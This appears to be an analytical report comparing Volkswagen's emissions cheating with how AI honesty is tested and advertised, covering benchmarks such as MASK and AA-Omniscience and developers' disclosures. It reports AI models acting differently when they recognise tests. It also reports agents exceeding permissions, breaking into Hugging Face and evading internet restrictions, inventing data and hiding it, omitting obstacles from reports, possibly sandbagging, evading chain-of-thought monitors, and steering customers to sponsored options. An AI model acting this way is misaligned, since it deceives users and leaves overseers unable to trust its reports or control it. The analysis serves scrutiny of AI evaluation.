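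In the European Union, a manufacturer needed *type approval* for each model from only one national authority to sell it in every member country. The authority relied on tests by companies called technical services, which the manufacturer chose and paid. A strict testing company could lose the manufacturer's business to a more lenient one. Researchers also studied this incentive among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Manufacturers could also choose which country's authority to apply to, so the authorities had a similar reason to be lenient.

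Officials were planning road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 km. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a group that was preparing road tests for the European Commission. The Commission had also considered laboratory tests with randomly generated speed patterns, which software like Volkswagen's could not store in advance.

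From September 2017, new models had to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment measuring their emissions. The laboratory limit for NOx from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but cars could at first emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. From 2020 the allowance for new models fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or 114 milligrams. Authorities also had to check cars that customers were already driving, since a manufacturer could prepare a car for its approval test but not every car it had sold.

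Regulation 2018/858, which applied from September 2020, added checks on cars after approval. Each country has to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The Commission can also test cars, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. A lenient approval therefore became less valuable, because another authority might later test the same model.

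Roadside measurements in European cities later showed that diesel cars approved under the road test emitted much less NOx than earlier ones. The laboratory limit had stayed at 80 milligrams throughout, so the road test probably accounts for much of the improvement, although the scandal gave manufacturers other reasons to reduce emissions.

The improvement in carbon dioxide figures was less durable. Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, and ICCT's *From laboratory to road* overview reports that it gave figures 21% higher on average than the old test. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quoted a warning from the institute that the new test also had loopholes and that the gap between laboratory and road emissions could grow again. In 2024 the ICCT estimated from German drivers' fuel records that the gap had grown from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to about 14% for cars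 registered in 2022. A better test may therefore need replacing once manufacturers have had a few years to adapt to it.

### Tuning a model to known tests

An AI developer can tune a model to a test, much as car makers did. The developer knows the public honesty tests and can train the model on similar questions, or keep adjusting it until its score rises. This may make the model more honest in general. But if the model mainly learns to answer questions of that type, its score will improve faster than its honesty with customers, even if nobody at the company means to mislead them.

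An outside assessor can make such tuning harder by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, which serves the same purpose as a random speed pattern. Testing a model on many kinds of task also helps, as the five American fuel tests did. Neither precaution is enough if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### When a model recognises a test

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that someone is testing it. Nobody has to program this ability, because test scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausibly convenient chance to cheat, and the vast amounts of text used to train a model will include material about AI tests.

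*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Humans scored 0.92.

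Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI looked for such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to consider written principles against deception before acting, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

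The researchers could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested explained part of this apparent improvement in honesty. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, while unawareness made them more common. The 0.4% figure is therefore good evidence about how the trained model behaved in these tests, but weaker evidence about how it would have behaved with customers.

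Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Such a count misses any suspicion the model does not voice, and it can include remarks that did not affect the model's behavior.

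A hypothetical example shows how much the effect could distort a published figure. Suppose a model misleads users in 1% of the cases it identifies as tests and 5% of all others, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its developer will measure a rate of 1.8%, while the rate for customers is 5%. If the next model differs only in recognising 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The developer could sincerely announce that its new model misleads people a third less often, although the rate for customers would still be 5%.

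ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step procedure for finding suspicious changes in emission controls through systematic vehicle tests, without access to the software. An assessor of AI models could similarly run one task several times, with and without details that suggest a test, and see whether the model's honesty changes. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine records of real conversations. Developers hold most of these records, and customers' privacy limits who else may read them, so outsiders cannot get them as easily as the West Virginia team rented a car.

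### Where the comparison fails

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to pass tests that the cars would otherwise have failed. Training that rewards good behaviour in recognisable tests could make a language model behave better in tests than with customers by accident. Finding that a model is less honest with customers is therefore much weaker evidence of fraud than Volkswagen's second set of engine settings was.

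A developer that knew its model behaved differently in tests than in use, and advertised only the test results, would be closer to Volkswagen, which kept denying the real cause of its cars' higher emissions on the road after regulators asked about it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead published the findings on o3 and Sonnet 4.5 that cast doubt on their own test results.

Investigators also had a better chance of proving what Volkswagen had done. Contag and colleagues could read the rule that switched the engine between modes, and found the official test patterns stored beside it. A neural network contains no such readable rule. Researchers can suppress signals that seem to mark a situation as a possible test, but they may choose the wrong signals or also change something else.

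Exhaust also has an agreed physical measure. Thompson and colleagues checked their portable device against laboratory instruments, so grams of NOx measured on the road could be compared with grams measured in the laboratory. Honesty has no such unit, and two assessors may disagree about whether an omission misled a user, or about what the model itself represented as true. If one assessor scored the laboratory tests and the other scored real conversations, a model could appear several times less honest in use even if it behaved the same way in both.

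## Honesty figures that developers publish, beside outside measurements

Honesty has no agreed measure, so anyone who publishes a figure for it has to decide what to count. Some researchers count lies by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. Others count wrong answers to factual questions and give credit for admitting ignorance. A model can do well by one method and badly by the other, so a developer with both results can choose which to advertise.

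### How MASK identifies a lie

To tell a lie from a mistake, a tester has to know what the model "believes". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this idea. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has about 1,500 examples, most of which concern a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

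1. The testers give the model a *pressure prompt*, which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful. They also ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
2. A second language model reads the answers and records what each one asserts. It treats a vague phrase such as "some people say" as taking no position. If the neutral answers contradict one another, it records that the model has no belief.
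3. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied. The program separately compares the belief with the truth, which measures accuracy.

Suppose a model writes a press statement for a politician who claims to have ended poverty. If it writes that the poverty rate was 4% but answers 11% when asked neutrally, it has lied. If it says 4% both times, it is wrong but honest.

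*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK. In some, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, invent statistics, or stand by a false claim it made earlier. In another, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Claude Mythos 5.1 had trouble with this kind of instruction.

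A model that has the right figure but drafts a misleading press statement for a client would misinform the people who read it. One could still object that "lying" is too strong a word, because the model is doing a copywriter's job. Ren and colleagues do not check the model's intent in each case. They chose situations in which somebody could plausibly be deceived, and left out obvious games such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese. They accept that people disagree about whether models believe anything, so by "belief" they mean an answer that stays the same without pressure.

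When Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Developers have since replaced all three. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so developers still cannot use rising accuracy as evidence of rising honesty. Ren and colleagues criticised Anthropic for confusing the two in 2023, when it defined its honesty tests as checks on whether a model gave accurate and factual information.

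The MASK score also depends on how one treats evasion. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as 100% minus the share of lies, so evading a question doesn't lower it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% by this measure, but none of the leading models they compared was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Claude must therefore have evaded the question or shown no belief in at least 27% of them. Where it had a belief and took a clear position, it lied at least 37% of the time.

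Small differences between models' MASK scores mean little, because the researchers agreed with the automatic verdict on only 86.4% of the 150 examples they checked by hand. They published 1,000 of the benchmark's examples and withheld 500 to detect whether a model did better on the public ones because it had trained on them. A developer's MASK score is better evidence if it includes the withheld examples.

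MASK counts only false statements as lies. If a coding agent fails at part of a task and leaves the failure out of its report, MASK would not count the omission, although the user ends up with a false belief.

### Tests that give credit for "I don't know"

Most factual tests count only right answers. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that much hallucination occurs because standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

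*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wrote 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model being tested has no web access. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and told that declining is better than being wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. It agreed with human markers more closely than the other models the researchers tried, but using it means that a Google product marks both Google's models and their rivals.

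Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.
- The *Omniscience Index* is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100.

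The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 on its "high" setting got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 81% because it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. In the table, the wrong-answer percentages, Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate and two of the index scores are calculated from the published figures.

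| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Each of the three models comes first on at least one measure. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models tested, and only two others scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

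In 2026, different models still ranked first for accuracy and for hallucination rate. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By June, it listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that had declined or partly answered about 99% of the questions it could not get right. A buyer would also want to know how many questions the model got right, which the hallucination rate does not measure.

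### How two developers can both claim a win

Suppose two developers give their models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% | B |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 17% | B |
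| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% | B |

A's developer can truthfully advertise that its model answers more questions correctly, and B's developer that its model gives a third as many false answers as A or, on the last measure, has just over a quarter of A's hallucination rate.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If an abstention does neither harm nor good, A is better only when a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone collecting ideas that she will check anyway might prefer A, but a lawyer looking for precedents should prefer B.

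The last measure can also get worse when a model gets better. If A learned the answers to the 10 questions on which it abstains, it would get 70 right and 30 wrong. Its users would be better off, but its hallucination rate would rise from 75% to 100%, because it would no longer abstain on anything.

The choice of denominator mattered in OpenAI's claims for GPT-5.2, which it described in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* of December 2025. Aigazine, a news site, relayed these figures for three successive models:

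| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A response usually contains several claims, so the share of bad responses is much higher than the share of bad claims. The response figure, 5.8%, matters more to someone who acts on the whole answer. Aigazine reported an improvement of roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The same figures give an improvement of 47% when counting claims and comparing with GPT-5.1, but only 21% when counting responses and comparing with GPT-5. The comparison with GPT-5.1 is more flattering because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5.

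### OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports in its safety overview that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The sentence compares the model with an older OpenAI model on a collection of OpenAI's own tests, but it does not give a rate for either model. It could describe a rise in omissions from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%, so a reader has to look for the size of the change in the card's detailed sections, one of which is titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) instead lists a test called "Coding Deception", so a reader comparing the two cards first has to find out whether they describe the same test.

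OpenAI reported that the new Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra but showed more signs of recognising tests, so its score is weaker evidence than the earlier model's. Mowshowitz goes further and regards similar scores as a sign of decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

The September card and the October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), each list only one hallucination test, which measures performance "in cases flagged by users". Real complaints are a sensible source of difficult questions, but users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test leaves out the most convincing fabrications. It may also favour new models. If users flagged an older model's answers, the test consists of questions that model got wrong, and a new model that makes just as many errors overall, but on different questions, will appear to have improved.

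OpenAI made a more favourable claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra, saying that the model made unreliable statements about its own abilities less often than earlier models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. It also said that in a test based on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Astra never exceeded its permissions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. Because those tests did not exist during training, OpenAI could not have tuned the model to them.

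### Anthropic on its Claude models

Anthropic also tends to compare its models with their predecessors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. A lead across so many measures is less likely to be due to luck. But it does not show how the model compares with GPT or Gemini, and "nearly every" does not identify the exceptions, which may be the results that matter most to a particular customer.

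A more specific claim is that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross the limits of its sandbox in 1.5% of cases and clearly reported every attempt. Only the attempts are evidence of honest reporting. If Anthropic ran 1,000 cases, there were about 15 attempts, and a model that hid 18% of its attempts would still have a 5% chance of reporting all 15. With 10,000 cases and 150 attempts, the same calculation would rule out a concealment rate above 2%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of cases, which can't be worked out from the 1.5% rate or from the fact that every attempt was reported.

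The closest outside results are for older models, and they favour Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least among the ten models whose MASK scores Ren and colleagues tabulated, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Omniscience Index when that test appeared. Neither result shows how Opus 5.5 would score, since a company's models do not improve on every measure with each release. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 did worse on MASK than the model it replaced.

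### Google's Gemini 4

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, an outside test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

The 45% condition is reasonable because it excludes models whose rate is low only because they answer almost nothing. But a different cut-off might change which model ranks first, and a developer that quoted the ranking without the condition would be overstating the result.

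Voss treats 4.2% as the share of all questions that the model answered falsely. If version 1.1 keeps the original definition, the true share is lower. A model that answered 45% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 4.2% would be wrong on 4.2% of the other 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. Artificial Analysis had listed 22% as the hallucination rate of a version of Grok 4.20. If that model got half the questions right, it was wrong on only 11% of them. Reading the rates this carelessly makes the developers look worse than they are.

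Voss reports that in January 2026 Dawn Bloxwich, Google DeepMind's director of responsible development, described hallucinations as an "unintended byproduct" of models' creativity. Buyers cannot tell from this description how often hallucinations occur.

A model can appear reliable on one type of task and unreliable on another. Voss cites a test by the company Vectara in which Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated in 3.3% of simple summaries. Jackson and colleagues asked a version of the same model to recall facts without a source text, and placed it among the models whose high hallucination rates made their answers unreliable. The Decoder reported that a later Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, topped AA-Omniscience while its hallucination rate remained high. Google and a rival could both have advertised truthfully, with Google citing first place in a test of reliability and the rival citing the high hallucination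 rate.

### The pass mark that xAI set for Grok

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, made MASK a condition of releasing its Grok models. Its risk management framework of August 2025 required a model to lie in fewer than half of the examples. The company reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4, and rates of 46% and 49% for two settings of Grok 4.1, which it released that November.

A published pass mark has an advantage over a rating such as "low risk", because anyone who runs the test can see whether the model meets it. But xAI's pass mark was easy to meet. Of the ten models in the table by Ren and colleagues, only DeepSeek-V3 (53.5%) and Grok 2 (63.0%) would have failed. Grok 4 was already on the market when the framework appeared, so xAI may have known the model's score when it set the pass mark.

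A pass mark can also obscure a decline in honesty. Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4, but both passed. If xAI used the 1,000 public examples, the 49% rate measured in the less honest setting is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 52%, so that setting may not have met the standard of below 50%. To be fairly sure that the true rate met this standard, a company would have had to require a measured rate of about 47%.

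In outside testing on AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 64%. By April 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list. This improvement does not show that Grok now lies less under pressure, because a model that readily says "I don't know" may still say something false when a situation rewards it.

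### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks in 2026. For its first report, they examined several chatbots' answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They marked the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

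Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a right. One stopped answering coherently.

A developer could quote the finding about falsehoods, while a critic could quote an earlier analysis by the same charity. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models had given it misinformation about fake content and false online claims, sometimes even after it had published a correction. The two findings do not conflict, because the questions were different, but they show how much a general verdict on chatbots depends on what the tester asks.

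Ten weeks of daily questions would produce about 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but to only 22 questions. A chatbot that always failed on just one of them would have an error rate of 4.5%, however long the test ran. Repetition is better for finding inconsistency, which a developer cannot detect by running each question once. If a chatbot gives the right answer on six days out of seven, a single run will usually record a success, although about one user in seven would get a wrong answer.

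Full Fact measured the quality of answers and did not try to find out what the models "believed", so its results provide little evidence about lying. It also has an interest of its own, because it argues for independent scrutiny of AI companies and offers to provide it. Its report includes the questions and model answers in an appendix, so readers can check its judgements.

### When somebody pays for the recommendation

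A developer's commercial interest can affect its model's answers as well as its claims about the model. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when the company deploying them earns more from one answer than from another.

Wu and colleagues simulated a flight-booking service. In the system prompt, they told the model that certain airlines paid the company a commission and asked it to favour those airlines, but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsored airlines at random so that a model's bias for or against a brand would not affect the result.

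Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Across all the models, customers who seemed well off got the worse recommendation more often (64%) than those who seemed poor (49%).

The models rarely lied about the flights. They more often misled customers by leaving something out. In 89% of cases, GPT-5.1 did not disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most protective of the four in its choice of flight, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in 98% of cases. In another scenario, GPT-5.1 recommended a service likely to harm the customer, such as a predatory lender, 71% of the time.

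A model that doesn't disclose a commission could still get a perfect score on MASK, because silence is not a false statement. It could also get a perfect score on AA-Omniscience. A developer could accurately advertise either result, but neither measures whether the model would disclose a commission to a customer booking a flight.

Wu and colleagues did not study real advertising systems, and their results do not show that ChatGPT's advertisements work in this way. Nor do they show that any developer trained its model to favour sponsors, since the instruction came from the system prompt. But the instruction was only a suggestion, and the models differed widely in how far they followed it, so the developers' training evidently affected their behaviour.

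### Where outside results agree with the developers

Outside tests support some of what developers have said. Jackson and colleagues found that several of the most accurate models often guessed when they did not know the answer, which fits OpenAI's account of what ordinary tests reward. xAI's unflattering figures for Grok 4 and 4.1 are consistent with the MASK results of early 2025, in which most models lied more than a third of the time. The early MASK and AA-Omniscience scores also lend some support to Anthropic's emphasis on honesty.

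In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "significantly fewer hallucinations", and two months later Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 81%. The apparent contradiction may come from different comparisons. OpenAI was describing an improvement over its earlier models, while Artificial Analysis compared GPT-5 with its rivals on questions chosen to be hard for the best models of the day. GPT-5 could have been much better than its predecessors and still have guessed more than Claude.

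A disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to explain, although it concerns ability rather than honesty. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's high-level tests of biological knowledge showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, whereas an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. A third group, SecureBio, found both declines and improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. If so, OpenAI's figure was wrong because the model had misled the company. The groups may instead have tested different skills.

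These cases are too few and too varied to show whether developers' own scores are generally too high. A researcher could test this by collecting every honesty score that developers published on public tests in a given year and having an independent laboratory repeat each test on the same version of the model with the same settings. If there were no bias, the differences should go in both directions. Among 20 pairs of scores, the developer's figure would then be the more flattering one in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time.

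The laboratory would have to work quickly, before the developers withdrew the models. Its comparison would also miss any test that a developer ran but did not publish.

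## Results that developers publish against their own interest

Developers sometimes publish results that make their models look worse. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model had become less reliable at telling users what it had done. An admission like this is easy to believe, but it is less clear whether it should also make OpenAI's favourable claims more believable.

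### Why an admission can be informative

A *statement against interest* is one that would harm its speaker if people believed it. American courts generally exclude second-hand testimony, but they admit some statements by absent speakers that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. Similarly, a fault that a developer reports in its own model is probably real, because a developer that invented one would lose customers and gain nothing.

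An admission may also be evidence that the developer is candid in general, because a dishonest firm would avoid making it. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid, publishing 80% of its bad results, or selective, publishing 10%. If the developer publishes a bad result, her belief that it is candid should rise from 50% to 89%. But if circumstances would have led even a selective developer to publish that result 70% of the time, her belief should rise only to 53%.

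A developer's tests may miss dishonest models, so even a buyer who is certain that the developer is candid should not accept all its favourable claims. If the tests missed 35% of dishonest models, instead of the 70% in the earlier worked example, a sincere developer's claim would raise her belief that the model is honest to 81% instead of 68%. When a developer admits a problem that its own tests found, she learns that the tests can catch some problems, but not how many they miss.

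### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and included an explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work.

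Jain also described a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved on "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. If an agent writing a report can't access a database it needs, for example, a lazy model gives up, while a more persistent one may get in some other way without asking and then leave this out of its summary.

The headlines were blunter than Jain's quoted words. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not say which two, so readers could not judge whether the decline was slight or severe. OpenAI's later description was milder. The opening of its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) mentions GPT-6.1 Astra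 only as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Some reports also discussed a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the agent was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

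The withdrawal came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

The delay was short. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade than it had planned, depending on the intended date in October. At annualised revenue of $50 billion, losing 1% of sales for that long would cost between $23 million and $64 million.

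A 1% change in OpenAI's value would matter far more. At the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in November, it would be worth $12.5 billion. The withdrawal could have raised the valuation by making OpenAI look careful, or lowered it by making its models look hard to control, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal went against OpenAI's financial interest.

### Other reasons to admit a fault

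OpenAI may have made the admission because the facts would have come out anyway. Outsiders would probably have noticed that the model was missing, since *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the previous model, mentions that GPT-6.1 already existed. But OpenAI could have given a more routine reason for the delay. The bad results came from internal tests, and customers couldn't discover the faults themselves because OpenAI had shelved the model. A leak was still possible, and the news reports don't make clear whether OpenAI approached the Journal or the Journal had already heard about the decision.

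The dates better support the explanation that OpenAI was already under investigation. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it from going ahead with new models without outside checks. A Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week of the withdrawal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI was still dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. A company in that position benefits from showing it can restrain itself. But the pressure mainly concerned what its agents had done to outside systems, and there is no sign that investigators knew about GPT-6.1's test results.

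An admission could also have hurt OpenAI in court. Florida's attorney general had already used Sam Altman's support for slowing AI development against him, saying that if Altman meant it, "he can join our ask to the court".

A third explanation is that the disclosure advertised the model's capability. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had scrapped the launch to "juice investor and public interest". He doubted this, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Reports did describe GPT-6.1 as better at complex tasks, but few customers want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was not selling the model.

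The explanation fits OpenAI's statement of 7 August about GPT-6 Astra better. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Companies that defend networks would want such capabilities, and OpenAI began releasing the model four weeks after the statement. But the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, which publicity alone would not have required.

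The remaining explanation is that a small admission protected a larger claim. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI also said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

On the day of the withdrawal, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published contrary results. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some attacks, the model created fake identities to deceive developers. AISI tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and said the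 model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. The figures therefore do not show how often customers would see such attacks.

AISI's results were about a model that OpenAI was selling, while OpenAI's admission was about one that customers would never use. Rejecting GPT-6.1 for exceeding its scope could make OpenAI appear strict about a standard that GPT-6 may not have met either. The shared date may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that OpenAI planned it. But in November the company cited the withdrawal as an example of how it was pacing its releases for safety, though a company that was simply careful would have done the same.

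The dates best support the explanation that OpenAI admitted the fault because it was under pressure, but they also fit the explanation that it was protecting a larger claim. Neither explanation gives the company a reason to invent the fault, so the admission is probably true. But both make the admission weaker evidence that OpenAI would be equally open when under less pressure.

### OpenAI's other disclosures in September

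OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges in one of its seven points that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

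OpenAI softened this by saying that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that the model was less likely to break safety rules overall. But the admission weakens the evidence for one of the favourable claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If both models had misbehaved in 200 tasks, and the monitors had caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, Sol would have received 160 flags and Astra 80.

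There is no evidence that this happened, since a model that can hide its misbehaviour when told to may not do so otherwise. But if OpenAI had only wanted to look honest, it could have admitted something less relevant, so this admission is fairly good evidence of candour. A reader can respond as the LessWrong post does, by ranking OpenAI's claims by how far they can be trusted. The post puts first the claim that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, and says that several of the reassuring claims seem unjustified.

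In mid-September OpenAI described further misbehaviour in internal tests, according to a report from the news agency DPA relayed by the Romanian site DCNews. When one model failed to find the data it needed, it invented data and at first tried to hide this. Another tried to upload files it had created so that it could cite them as sources. OpenAI also found that a model had written notes recommending that it break free of "roles and identities" and treat the user as an equal, but saw no later change in the model's behaviour.

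These disclosures came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, which again supports the explanation that OpenAI was under pressure. But these facts were less likely to come out if OpenAI had stayed silent. Outsiders might have found fabricated files on the internet, but they had little chance of learning that a model had invented data in an internal test. The disclosures are also poor advertising, because customers don't want to pay for research with false sources.

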